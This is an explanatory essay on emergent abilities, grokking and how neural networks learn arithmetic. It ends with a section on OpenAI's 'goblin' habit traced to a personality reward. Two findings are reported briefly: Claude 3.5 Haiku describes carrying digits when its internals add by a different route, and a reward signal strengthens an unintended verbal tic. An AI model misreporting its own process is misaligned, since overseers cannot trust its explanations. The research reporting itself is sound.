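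The 15 language models have 6 to 48 layers, and the task needs only two, so their architecture doesn't force them to fail. The limit results from how their learned parameters handle several letters at once. Nobody programmed it, and no single component contains it. Much smaller networks learned a nearly perfect method when trained on the test itself, while the language models learned a partly successful one from ordinary text. A developer could therefore try to raise the limit through further training, without changing the architecture.

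### Larger models and models that reason

All the models in Gong's study date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest is small by current standards. Gong warns that the findings about particular heads may not apply to larger models, because individual heads mattered less as model size increased. But the benefit of weakening the other letters grew with size, up to 14 billion parameters.

Other tests suggest that interference persists in much larger models. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters retrieved information less accurately as the amount of interfering material grew, regardless of total input length. The models resemble people only in part, though. In *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models conflicting information and found that they retained earlier items at the expense of recent ones,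 which is the opposite of the human pattern.

Language models also do much better when they only have to repeat information. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2024, which could repeat 50 digits in order almost without error. People typically manage about seven. When the models had to reverse 15 digits, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 83%. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* describes the same contrast in 15 leading models. On 3-back, the six models scored between 67% and 85%, compared with about 75% for people. If a third of the letters were matches, as in the ChatGPT study, a model could score 67% by always answering "no match".

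De Langis and colleagues also tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Reasoning didn't consistently help them reverse digits or remember words while judging sentences, and some models repeated themselves without reaching an answer. But it helped a lot in a task where the model had to respond to the middle letter of a row and ignore the letters on either side. When the outer letters called for a different response, Llama 3.1 8B was right 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a version trained to reason.

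Hu and Lewis didn't give the reasoning models the N-back test. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) includes N-back results for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and some reasoning models, but it studies how well models imitate human memory rather than how accurately they can do the task. A reasoning model could list the last N letters before each answer, and Hu and Lewis's results suggest this would help considerably.

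## Abilities that appear suddenly in larger models

Larger language models can sometimes do things that smaller models of the same design can't do at all. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, came in several sizes. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that the versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

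The training loss, by contrast, falls smoothly as models grow, so developers can forecast it well. Ganguli and colleagues compare the loss to a season's average weather, and performance on a single task to one day's weather. Three-digit sums make up a tiny part of the training text, so a model's skill at them can change quickly with almost no effect on the total loss.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases, which they called emergent abilities. These are some of the sizes at which abilities first appeared:

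| Task | Model family | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Exam-style questions on many subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion |
| Exam-style questions on many subjects | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

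*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that even the largest version did little better than chance at the last of these tasks, comparing word meanings. It suggested that the cause might be the model's design, in which each position can draw only on earlier ones, and that a model reading in both directions might do better. PaLM kept the one-directional design but succeeded by being larger.

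The sizes in the table can vary between model families, even for the same task. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored close to chance, while a version of PaLM with only 62 billion scored above it. They suggest that PaLM may have had better training data.

### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has five digits, and that a model gets each digit right with probability p, whatever happens with the others. If only a completely correct answer counts, then

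accuracy = p × p × p × p × p = p⁵

| Chance of getting one digit right | Whole answers right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next, and the number of wrong digits falls steadily. But the share of correct answers stays near zero at first and then rises sharply, from 3% at p = 0.5 to 59% at p = 0.9.

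We can run the same calculation backwards on GPT-3's results. If the answers had three digits each, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of single digits right. Going from 6 to 13 billion parameters roughly doubles the model's size, while going from 13 to 175 billion doubles it almost four times. On this estimate, accuracy per digit rose by about 19 percentage points per doubling at first and by about 13 after that, so there was no sudden acceleration. The estimate is rough, partly because a model's errors on different digits aren't really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge.

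Small tests can make the jump look sharper. A model that gets 0.2% of answers right will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, every GPT-3 model they tested did better than chance, including the smallest. Accuracy also fell with answer length, roughly as the formula predicts.

Multiple-choice tests have a different problem. If a question has two options and the model gives the right one a probability of 49%, it scores nothing, but at 51% it gets full marks. The Brier score avoids this jump by using the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer, which here falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. Several abilities of Google's LaMDA models appeared suddenly under multiple-choice scoring, but improved smoothly when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score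 instead.

More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, multiple choice and exact match with the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps where nobody had reported any. A family of networks that read handwritten digits improved smoothly with size, but their scores jumped when the researchers gave credit only for reading several digits in a row without a mistake.

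Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six tasks, they found that small models' loss improved while their accuracy stayed close to chance. They thought scoring was at most part of the answer, because it didn't explain why accuracy rose sharply at one size and not another. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the reported emergent abilities were probably a product of the scoring, not that language models never have any.

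### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

A smooth measure isn't necessarily better. Counting wrong digits, for example, ignores how much each digit matters. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) gives the example of 10 + 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, but 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. A model could get much better at addition without its score changing.

People who use a model may also care about the threshold itself, since one wrong digit in an invoice's total makes the invoice wrong. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar point about unscrambling words. A measure that gave partial credit improved steadily and then levelled off as models grew, but it gave little indication of how often the models found the right word, which is probably what people want to know.

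Some jumps remain when researchers use continuous measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models did no better than chance on certain tasks until their training loss fell below a particular value, whichever kind of measure the researchers used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers do not yet know which of the others reflect a real change inside the network.

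Du and colleagues proposed calling an ability emergent if it appears only in models with a lower training loss, rather than only in larger models. This addresses a weakness of the older definition, because a small model trained for longer can reach the same loss as a larger one. When they kept the training text and architecture the same, models with the same loss performed equally well on the tasks, whatever their size.

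The loss has to be measured under comparable conditions. A model trained on simple children's stories could have a very low loss and still be unable to answer questions about chemistry. And if an ability does depend on reaching a certain loss, developers can't determine that value from models that haven't reached it.

### Identical models that succeed or fail by chance

Most studies of emergent abilities train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many, and found that models of the same size often split into two groups, one that had mastered a task and one that had failed. The models in each experiment shared a design and the same kind of training data, and differed only in their seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting values of the parameters.

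Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers, 200 of each size, to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on numbers with 40. At many sizes, some networks got most of the longer sums right and others got almost none, with few in between. The split remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce a jump. Suppose a successful model scores 90% and a failed one scores 0%, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises evenly, from 18% to 36%, 54% and 72%. But a laboratory that trains one model of each size might get scores of 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%, and conclude that the ability requires a model of at least the third size. Another laboratory might get 0%, 90%, 0% and 90%.

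The networks still had to reach a minimum size to learn to add the longer numbers, which was three layers in one series of experiments and two attention heads per layer in another. But most networks began to succeed only at larger sizes, so a researcher who trained only one network at each size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

Zhao and colleagues couldn't afford to train large language models from scratch dozens of times, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some models scored about 0% and others scored 25% or more. Since guessing among four options gives 25%, a score near zero means that a model wasn't answering in the required format. The jump therefore came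 mostly from learning to answer in that format rather than from knowing the answers. Models with three times as many parameters all scored about 25% or more after training on the same mixture.

A network that fails may also have learned a different rule. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, turning "The unicorn that can sing does move" into "Does the unicorn that can sing move?" The other moves whichever auxiliary comes first, producing "Can the unicorn that sing does move?" Most of the six-layer networks always applied the correct rule, but some always applied the wrong one.

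These results pose a problem for a definition based on training loss. The 80 Qwen models split into two groups in their results on the questions, but not in their overall training loss. Near a threshold, one model may therefore have an ability that another with almost the same loss lacks.

### What changes inside the network

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when abilities appear during training. It uses Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies, called checkpoints, throughout training. The study covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Training lasts 143,000 steps, and for most of that time the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

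In one task, the model was given a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and had to supply that number. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In a typical run, the probability the model assigned to the right number stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The results were similar for continuing a numbered list and for working out which of two people in a sentence had received something.

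A graph of probability could still hide gradual progress, since a rise from 0.01% to 1% looks almost flat. But two of the important attention heads changed over the same interval. Before the jump, they spread their attention roughly evenly over the text. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the number the model had to copy.

To test whether these patterns produced the ability, Baherwani and colleagues took the first checkpoint that could do the task and the one just before it. They gave both models the same text, then replaced one head's attention weights in the earlier model with those from the later model. That head then drew information from the same positions in the text as it did in the later model, but the information itself and all the other calculations still came from the earlier model.

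They tried this with each head separately and picked the 16 that most raised the probability of the right answer. No single head was enough, but when they replaced the weights of all 16 together, the earlier model recovered most of the later model's performance. The earlier model could therefore already use the information once it had found it, and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

Changing a specific mechanism changed the ability, which is the kind of evidence Berti and colleagues ask for. But copying consists mostly of finding the right token, so the borrowed attention weights supply much of the answer. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same text. With different strings to copy, the sets of important heads overlapped by only 23% on average in the largest models, though chance would give about 5%. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters,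 and the tasks were elementary.

Experiments with artificial tasks suggest why attention patterns can form so abruptly. In one, a network was given 16 random binary digits and had to work out 16 new ones. Each new digit depended on whether the sum of three particular earlier digits was odd or even. Knowing only two of the three is no better than guessing, so training does little to reinforce a head that has found part of the pattern. The network learned the new digits one at a time, each suddenly after a long period without progress. When Baherwani and colleagues raised the attention scores for the right digits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

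Networks with more attention heads also did better on the artificial tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches for a useful pattern separately, so more heads have a better chance of finding one. This could explain why larger language models acquire abilities earlier and more reliably. The smooth fall in training loss is compatible with sudden gains in individual skills, because a language model learns a huge number of skills at different times, and many small jumps add up to a smooth curve.

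### Forecasting what a larger model will do

If many jumps average out, it should be easier to forecast a broad test score than the arrival of one particular skill. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, forecast scores on twelve standard tests. These researchers, at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a simple formula to the results:

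−log Q = A / C^α

Here Q is the share of answers that are right, adjusted so that guessing scores zero, and C is the amount of computation used in training. A and α are positive numbers fitted separately for each test. With α = 0.3, for example, a model that scores 1% would score 10% with ten times the computation, 31% with a hundred times and 56% with a thousand times.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that if the loss on each token falls as a power of the model's size, and an answer counts as correct only if every token is right, then −log of the accuracy also falls as a power of size. A sharp rise in accuracy can therefore follow a formula with only two adjustable numbers.

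Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error was 2 percentage points, ranging from half a point on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on school maths problems. But they fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too erratic. The method can predict how fast an ability will improve after it has appeared, but hasn't been shown to predict when it will first appear.

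Forecasts for individual tasks are less dependable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite earlier work by Lourie which found that as few as 39% of tasks improved in a regular way as models grew. Their own experiments show that even the training loss of small models is easy to misjudge. At each model size, they tried up to 256 combinations of settings such as the size of the training steps. They saw no regular relationship between model size and loss with 4 or 16 combinations. With 64 they saw one, and with 256 it was accurate enough to extrapolate.

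Small models are more sensitive to these settings than larger ones. Among models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings gave a loss close to the best possible, compared with 28.1% among models with 134 million. Some small models may therefore fail at a task because their settings were poorly chosen, although Lourie and colleagues measured loss and not individual abilities.

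Zhao and colleagues' results suggest making separate forecasts of the chance that a model will acquire an ability and of how well it will perform if it does. Estimating the chance requires training many models of each size, which is cheap for small models and extremely expensive for large ones. The uncertainty may shrink as models grow, because most training runs eventually produce the ability. A developer can then be fairly confident that a model will acquire an ability if nearly all somewhat smaller models have it, but much less confident if only a few do.

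### Not predicted, not predictable and not programmed

People sometimes call an ability emergent because nobody predicted it, but that doesn't show it was unpredictable. For example, OpenAI's researchers had expected that a model might need a different design to compare word meanings well, and PaLM later succeeded at it. They might have made a better forecast with more models and a smoother measure.

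Calling an ability unpredictable means claiming that no amount of work on smaller models would have revealed when it would appear. Schaeffer and colleagues weakened this claim for many tasks by finding steady progress underneath the sudden jumps. Zhao and Baherwani support a limited version of it, in which researchers may be able to estimate how likely a model is to learn a skill, but not whether a particular training run will succeed, or at which step.

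Whether an ability appears suddenly and whether it can be predicted have little to do with whether anyone programmed it. Even if GPT-3's accuracy at addition had risen in a straight line, and OpenAI had forecast every point on it, nobody would have programmed the model with the rule for carrying a digit. The time-sharing computer's limit of 35 users was also predictable, though nobody programmed it. By contrast, someone wrote a lottery program's instruction to draw six random numbers, but nobody can predict which ones it will draw.

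Wei and his colleagues disagree with Schaeffer and his colleagues about how abilities grow with model size and whether anyone can forecast them, but both groups agree that training produced the abilities. Researchers have to examine the network itself to find out what procedure it uses to add two numbers, because that procedure can't be inferred from whether the ability grew smoothly or suddenly.

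## How neural networks learn to add

A conventional program for adding long numbers can use the method taught in schools. It works through the columns from right to left and does three things in each:

- total = top digit + bottom digit + carry
- carry = 1 if total is 10 or more, otherwise 0
- digit to write = total − 10 × carry

For 36 + 59, the right-hand column comes to 15, so the program writes 5 and carries 1. The next column comes to 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95. The carry rule is explicit in the code, and changing both 10s to 8s would make the program add in base 8.

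A trained network has no lines of code written for addition. It may have stored the answers to particular sums, or it may contain a general method that nobody wrote. To find out which, researchers test it on sums that weren't in its training data, then examine its internal workings.

### Addition on a clock

The learned method that researchers understand best comes from a very small transformer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add modulo 113. The numbers start again at 0 after 112, like hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 is 37. The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

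The method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. Nine o'clock is at 270 degrees, and five hours adds another 150. The total is 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which together fix a point on a circle. For 9 o'clock these are 0 and −1, and for 5 o'clock they are −0.87 and 0.5. Adding the two cosines would not give the cosine of the combined angle, but two identities from school trigonometry do the job:

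cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, so the answer is again 2 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this point. Here 2 o'clock scores 1, 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock score 0.87, and 8 o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1.

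On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring numbers are about 3 degrees apart. The right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998, a margin too small to be reliable. The trained network in effect uses five clocks at once. On these, adding 1 moves the hand by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places instead of one. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total, and an answer one too high would score about −2.

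### Removing parts of the network

Wave-like patterns in the weights could have been a by-product of training, so Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depended on them. Removing any one of the five clocks from the network's output made its predictions much worse, and removing all five made them no better than chance. Keeping only the five clocks reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful noise.

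They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with trigonometric formulas. The loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change.

Researchers have found the same kind of method in other networks. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports that networks trained on modular addition needed only five such wave patterns, and failed without them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a network that generates pictures of the answers and also uses trigonometric identities. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites experiments in which different training settings produced networks that added in different ways.

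A network can also contain a rule that researchers miss because they look for it in the wrong form. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use nearly every possible clock at once, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the pattern becomes simple if each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7, the same result as 2 × 6 = 12. The network multiplies by adding exponents, which it does with a few clocks.

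### From memorised answers to a general method

The network trained by Nanda and colleagues began by memorising. After about 1,400 passes through the training data, it could answer the sums it had practised but did badly on all the others. Its accuracy on new sums stayed low until around pass 10,000, then rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed switch to a general method grokking.

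The change inside the network was gradual. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at each stage of training, first with only the five clocks and then without them. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it relied increasingly on the clocks, but its accuracy on new sums hardly changed. The memorised answers were still there, and presumably overrode the better answers from the clocks. They faded between passes 9,400 and 14,000, and accuracy on new sums jumped.

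The cause was probably weight decay, a common setting that makes training shrink every weight slightly at each step. Memorising and trigonometry both gave the right answers to the training sums, but trigonometry needed smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never grokked. With enough training data, accuracy on training sums and new sums improved together, without a delay. Even knowing the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

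Grokking also depends on the size of the network. In May 2026 Song and Ye published experiments on two-layer transformers of many sizes, trained mainly on modular division. The smallest networks couldn't learn the task. Somewhat larger ones learned the general method straight away, and only even larger ones memorised first and grokked later.

The size at which networks began to grok depended more on how fast they memorised and generalised than on whether they had room to memorise their training data. At the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured, about 55,000 parameters would be enough to memorise the training data for division modulo 113, but networks well above that size still generalised at once. Larger networks memorise and generalise faster, but memorisation speeds up more steeply with size, so beyond a certain size networks memorise first and grokking begins.

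Song and Ye timed memorisation separately by giving networks random answers to learn. Their fitted formulas imply that for the prime 113, the two times are equal at roughly 240,000 parameters. This overestimates the size required, because across ten primes, consistent grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller than the size at which the measured times were equal. The formulas also predicted that for primes above about 168, no network of any size would grok in every run. Song and Ye found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. The size at which grokking begins is an emergent threshold, much like the threshold of 35 users.

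### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A language model learns to add from ordinary text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. The researchers built a second network that imitates the model's neurons with 30 million "features", units that often respond to a single recognisable thing. They traced which features led to an answer, then tested their findings by changing those features in the real model.

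"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other handles only the last digits, and has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to an answer ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

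This method doesn't need a separate carry, because the estimate already includes it. But the estimate has to be within 5 of the right answer. If the first path had arrived at 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But they had traced the answer in that conversation to the same features as before. The model probably learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but learned to add through whatever changes reduced its loss. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence about what happens inside it.

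The last-digit feature was also active outside this sum, in a table of astronomical observations and in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the volume's publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature looks like part of a general procedure, although Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

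### Rules of thumb or trigonometry?

Researchers who studied other language models disagreed about whether the models used a single method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. For each kind of arithmetic, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers did most of the computation. Many responded to simple patterns. One neuron, for example, was active in subtractions whose answer was between 150 and 180, and made all the numbers in that range more likely. For 226 − 68, it made the right answer, 158, slightly more likely, and so did other neurons that responded to other patterns.

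Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of thumb of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other sums fell less. They concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or a memorised list of answers. When a model got a sum wrong, many of its rules usually applied, but they boosted the right answer too little. In Pythia-6.9B, the model whose training the researchers could follow, the rules accumulated gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

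Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found much more order in two of the same models and a close relative of a third. The models represented each number from 0 to 99 as a position on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and a position along a line. To test this, they gave GPT-J a sum with one number altered, then replaced its internal representation of that number with one calculated from the circles and the line for the original number. This had about 86% of the effect of restoring the model's own representation of the original number. They concluded that the models add by rotation, like the network that added modulo 113, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers' angles.

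*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) largely reconciles these results for one model, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers found 28 neurons in the model's eighteenth layer, about 0.2% of the neurons there, that perform most of that layer's computation for addition. Switching off these 28 neurons reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

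Individually, these neurons resemble rules of thumb, such as one that responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum. But they fall into groups that each work on one circle. Each neuron pushes the result in its own direction on the circle, and the pushes combine to give the angle of the right answer. When the model works with months, days or hours, more than half of the neurons can also multiply a quantity derived from one number by a quantity derived from the other. The trigonometric identities require such products, though Feucht and colleagues didn't show that the neurons follow the identities exactly. The rules of thumb therefore seem to be parts of a larger trigonometric method, at least in this model and for addition.

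Each circle contributes something different. On the circle that repeats every 100 numbers, neighbouring sums are only 3.6 degrees apart, so it helps more with estimating the sum than with finding it exactly. Neighbouring sums are easier to tell apart on the circle for 10, where they are 36 degrees apart, and on the circle for 2, where they are on opposite sides. When the researchers switched off the two neurons for odd and even, the model became more likely to choose a number next to the right one. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku divide the work in a similar way.

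Llama-3.1-8B uses the same neurons to work out which month is six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, rather than going round a circle of 12 months, and later layers turn 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by copying part of the model's internal state from the month question into an unrelated sum. In over 60% of such tests, the model gave the expected number or that number plus 100, such as 14 or 114. When the model named the wrong month, it had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

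*Close enough?* (2026) describes research on a hidden carry signal in language models. In longer additions, of about ten digits, noise can push this signal over the boundary between two digits, so the answer is off by one. The conventional program doesn't have this weakness because its carry is always exactly 0 or 1.

Designers' choices also influence which method a network learns. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), wave patterns appear in the number representations of all kinds of language models. But in networks trained from scratch on addition alone, these patterns depended on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

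### Writing a program into a network's weights

Programmers can also put a rule into a transformer without training. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns a short, readable program into a transformer's weights. It translates each step of the program into an attention head or a group of neurons, assigns these to layers and sets their weights.

One example program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. When the program is compiled into a neural network, neurons mark every x with 1 and every other token with 0. An attention head then gives equal weight to all the tokens so far and takes the average. For the text "x a c x", the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The head works like any other, except that the compiler set its parameters from a written program.

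Tracr's networks could do nothing except run their programs. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, added a compiled arithmetic circuit to two existing language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. Developers usually get exact arithmetic by letting a model call an ordinary program, but this circuit is part of the network and needed no training examples. It adds up to 2.4 million non-zero weights, less than 0.06% of the total. These are the percentages of correct answers in one test of addition, subtraction and multiplication with numbers of up to six digits:

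| Version | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.7 | 73.7 |
| Fine-tuned on 12,800 examples | 42.2 | 61.7 |
| With the compiled circuit | 96.7 | 99.7 |

Fine-tuning improved Granite's arithmetic but made Qwen's worse. Adding the circuit barely changed the models' scores on 4,392 questions from other tests, mostly of reasoning. The circuit also stayed inactive in all 11,134 checks with text it wasn't meant to handle.

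An earlier version of the circuit for Granite shows how a correct rule can still cause mistakes. It wrote answers one digit at a time, whereas Granite normally uses a single token for up to three digits. On 60 school maths problems, the model's score fell from 68% to 37%. It failed 19 problems it had solved before, although the circuit had calculated correctly in 18 of them. The learned part of the model had misread the single digits, for instance as decimals. Each part worked properly by itself, so the failure was emergent. Sah fixed it by making the circuit write numbers in Granite's usual tokens.

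Others have compiled larger programs. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists a processor and a file system, both built into Qwen models. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), leading language models devised strategies for a game and wrote the weights of small networks to carry them out, though ordinary code played the game better than these networks did. One network used only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and many of its units acted as on/off switches. Neither a person nor a training process chose those weights, although the strategy behind them was explicit.

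### Whether a network contains a rule

A compiled network and a trained one are both files of numbers. Someone who received Tracr's weights without the program would have to look for the rule by experiment, as Nanda and colleagues did. Lindner and colleagues made the compiler partly so that researchers could test their methods on a network whose rule they already know.

The network that adds modulo 113 has about 226,000 parameters, but a formula with five clocks and a strength for each closely reproduces its output and gives a lower loss than the network. This comes close to the short, predictive description that Krakauer and colleagues require for emergence. The methods in Llama and Claude are less exact, and researchers have mapped only parts of them, but those parts also work on many sums and in many contexts.

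Programmed and learned behaviours differ in how they got into the system, and either kind can exist with or without a rule. A programmer could type in all 12,769 answers to addition modulo 113, and the program would be explicitly programmed but contain no rule for adding. Training alone produced the small transformer's behaviour both at pass 1,400, when it had only memorised answers, and at pass 14,000, when it could add.

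## ChatGPT's goblins: a habit produced by a reward

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1, a model for ChatGPT, and some users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's staff checked its answers for verbal tics. They included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had come across a few examples. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors. For example, ChatGPT might call a fault in a program a little goblin in the code.

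OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces the habit to a reward signal the company had designed for another purpose. Developers often notice a fault in a model because a test score drops, which may point them to a recent change. The goblins didn't lower any test score, and a single goblin in an answer looked harmless. The habit became obvious only over several versions of the model.

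### From the word to the reward

A rise of 175% can be small in absolute terms, for example from 4 answers in 100,000 to 11. At first OpenAI wasn't especially worried. A few months later, after the release of GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a much bigger increase, and OpenAI looked at where the goblins were appearing.

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy". Choosing it added a system prompt that described the model as a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor and told it to make fun of pretension. The passages of this prompt that OpenAI has published don't mention goblins. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining third, so a Nerdy response had, on average, about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as a response without that personality.

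This made it unlikely that the model was just copying an internet trend, which should have affected all the personalities more evenly. The prompt could explain part of the difference, since a model told to be playful might well talk about goblins. But the habit had grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was strengthening it.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. Keeping the task the same matters because answers to a request for a fairy tale will mention goblins more often than answers to a question about tax, and the two may get different scores for other reasons.

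The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures.

That percentage shows how consistent the preference was, not how strong, but even a weak preference can have a large effect if training applies it many times. As an invented example, suppose that one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin and that each round of training raises the odds of a mention by 5%. After 100 rounds, about 12% of answers will mention one. The goblins may not have caused the higher scores. If answers with goblins were also more playful in other ways, training would still have made goblins more common, because it reinforces the whole answer.

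Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already produces occasionally, which is why it failed to teach a model random two-digit codes. The first goblins must therefore have come from earlier training, probably from ordinary text. OpenAI doesn't explain why its reward favoured goblins over other creatures or characters, such as wizards.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers given under the Nerdy prompt, so it still had to explain the goblins in other answers. It checked how often goblins had appeared over the course of training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates had risen in nearly the same proportion. If goblins became four times as common in Nerdy answers, for example, they became about four times as common in the others, though from a much lower starting point.

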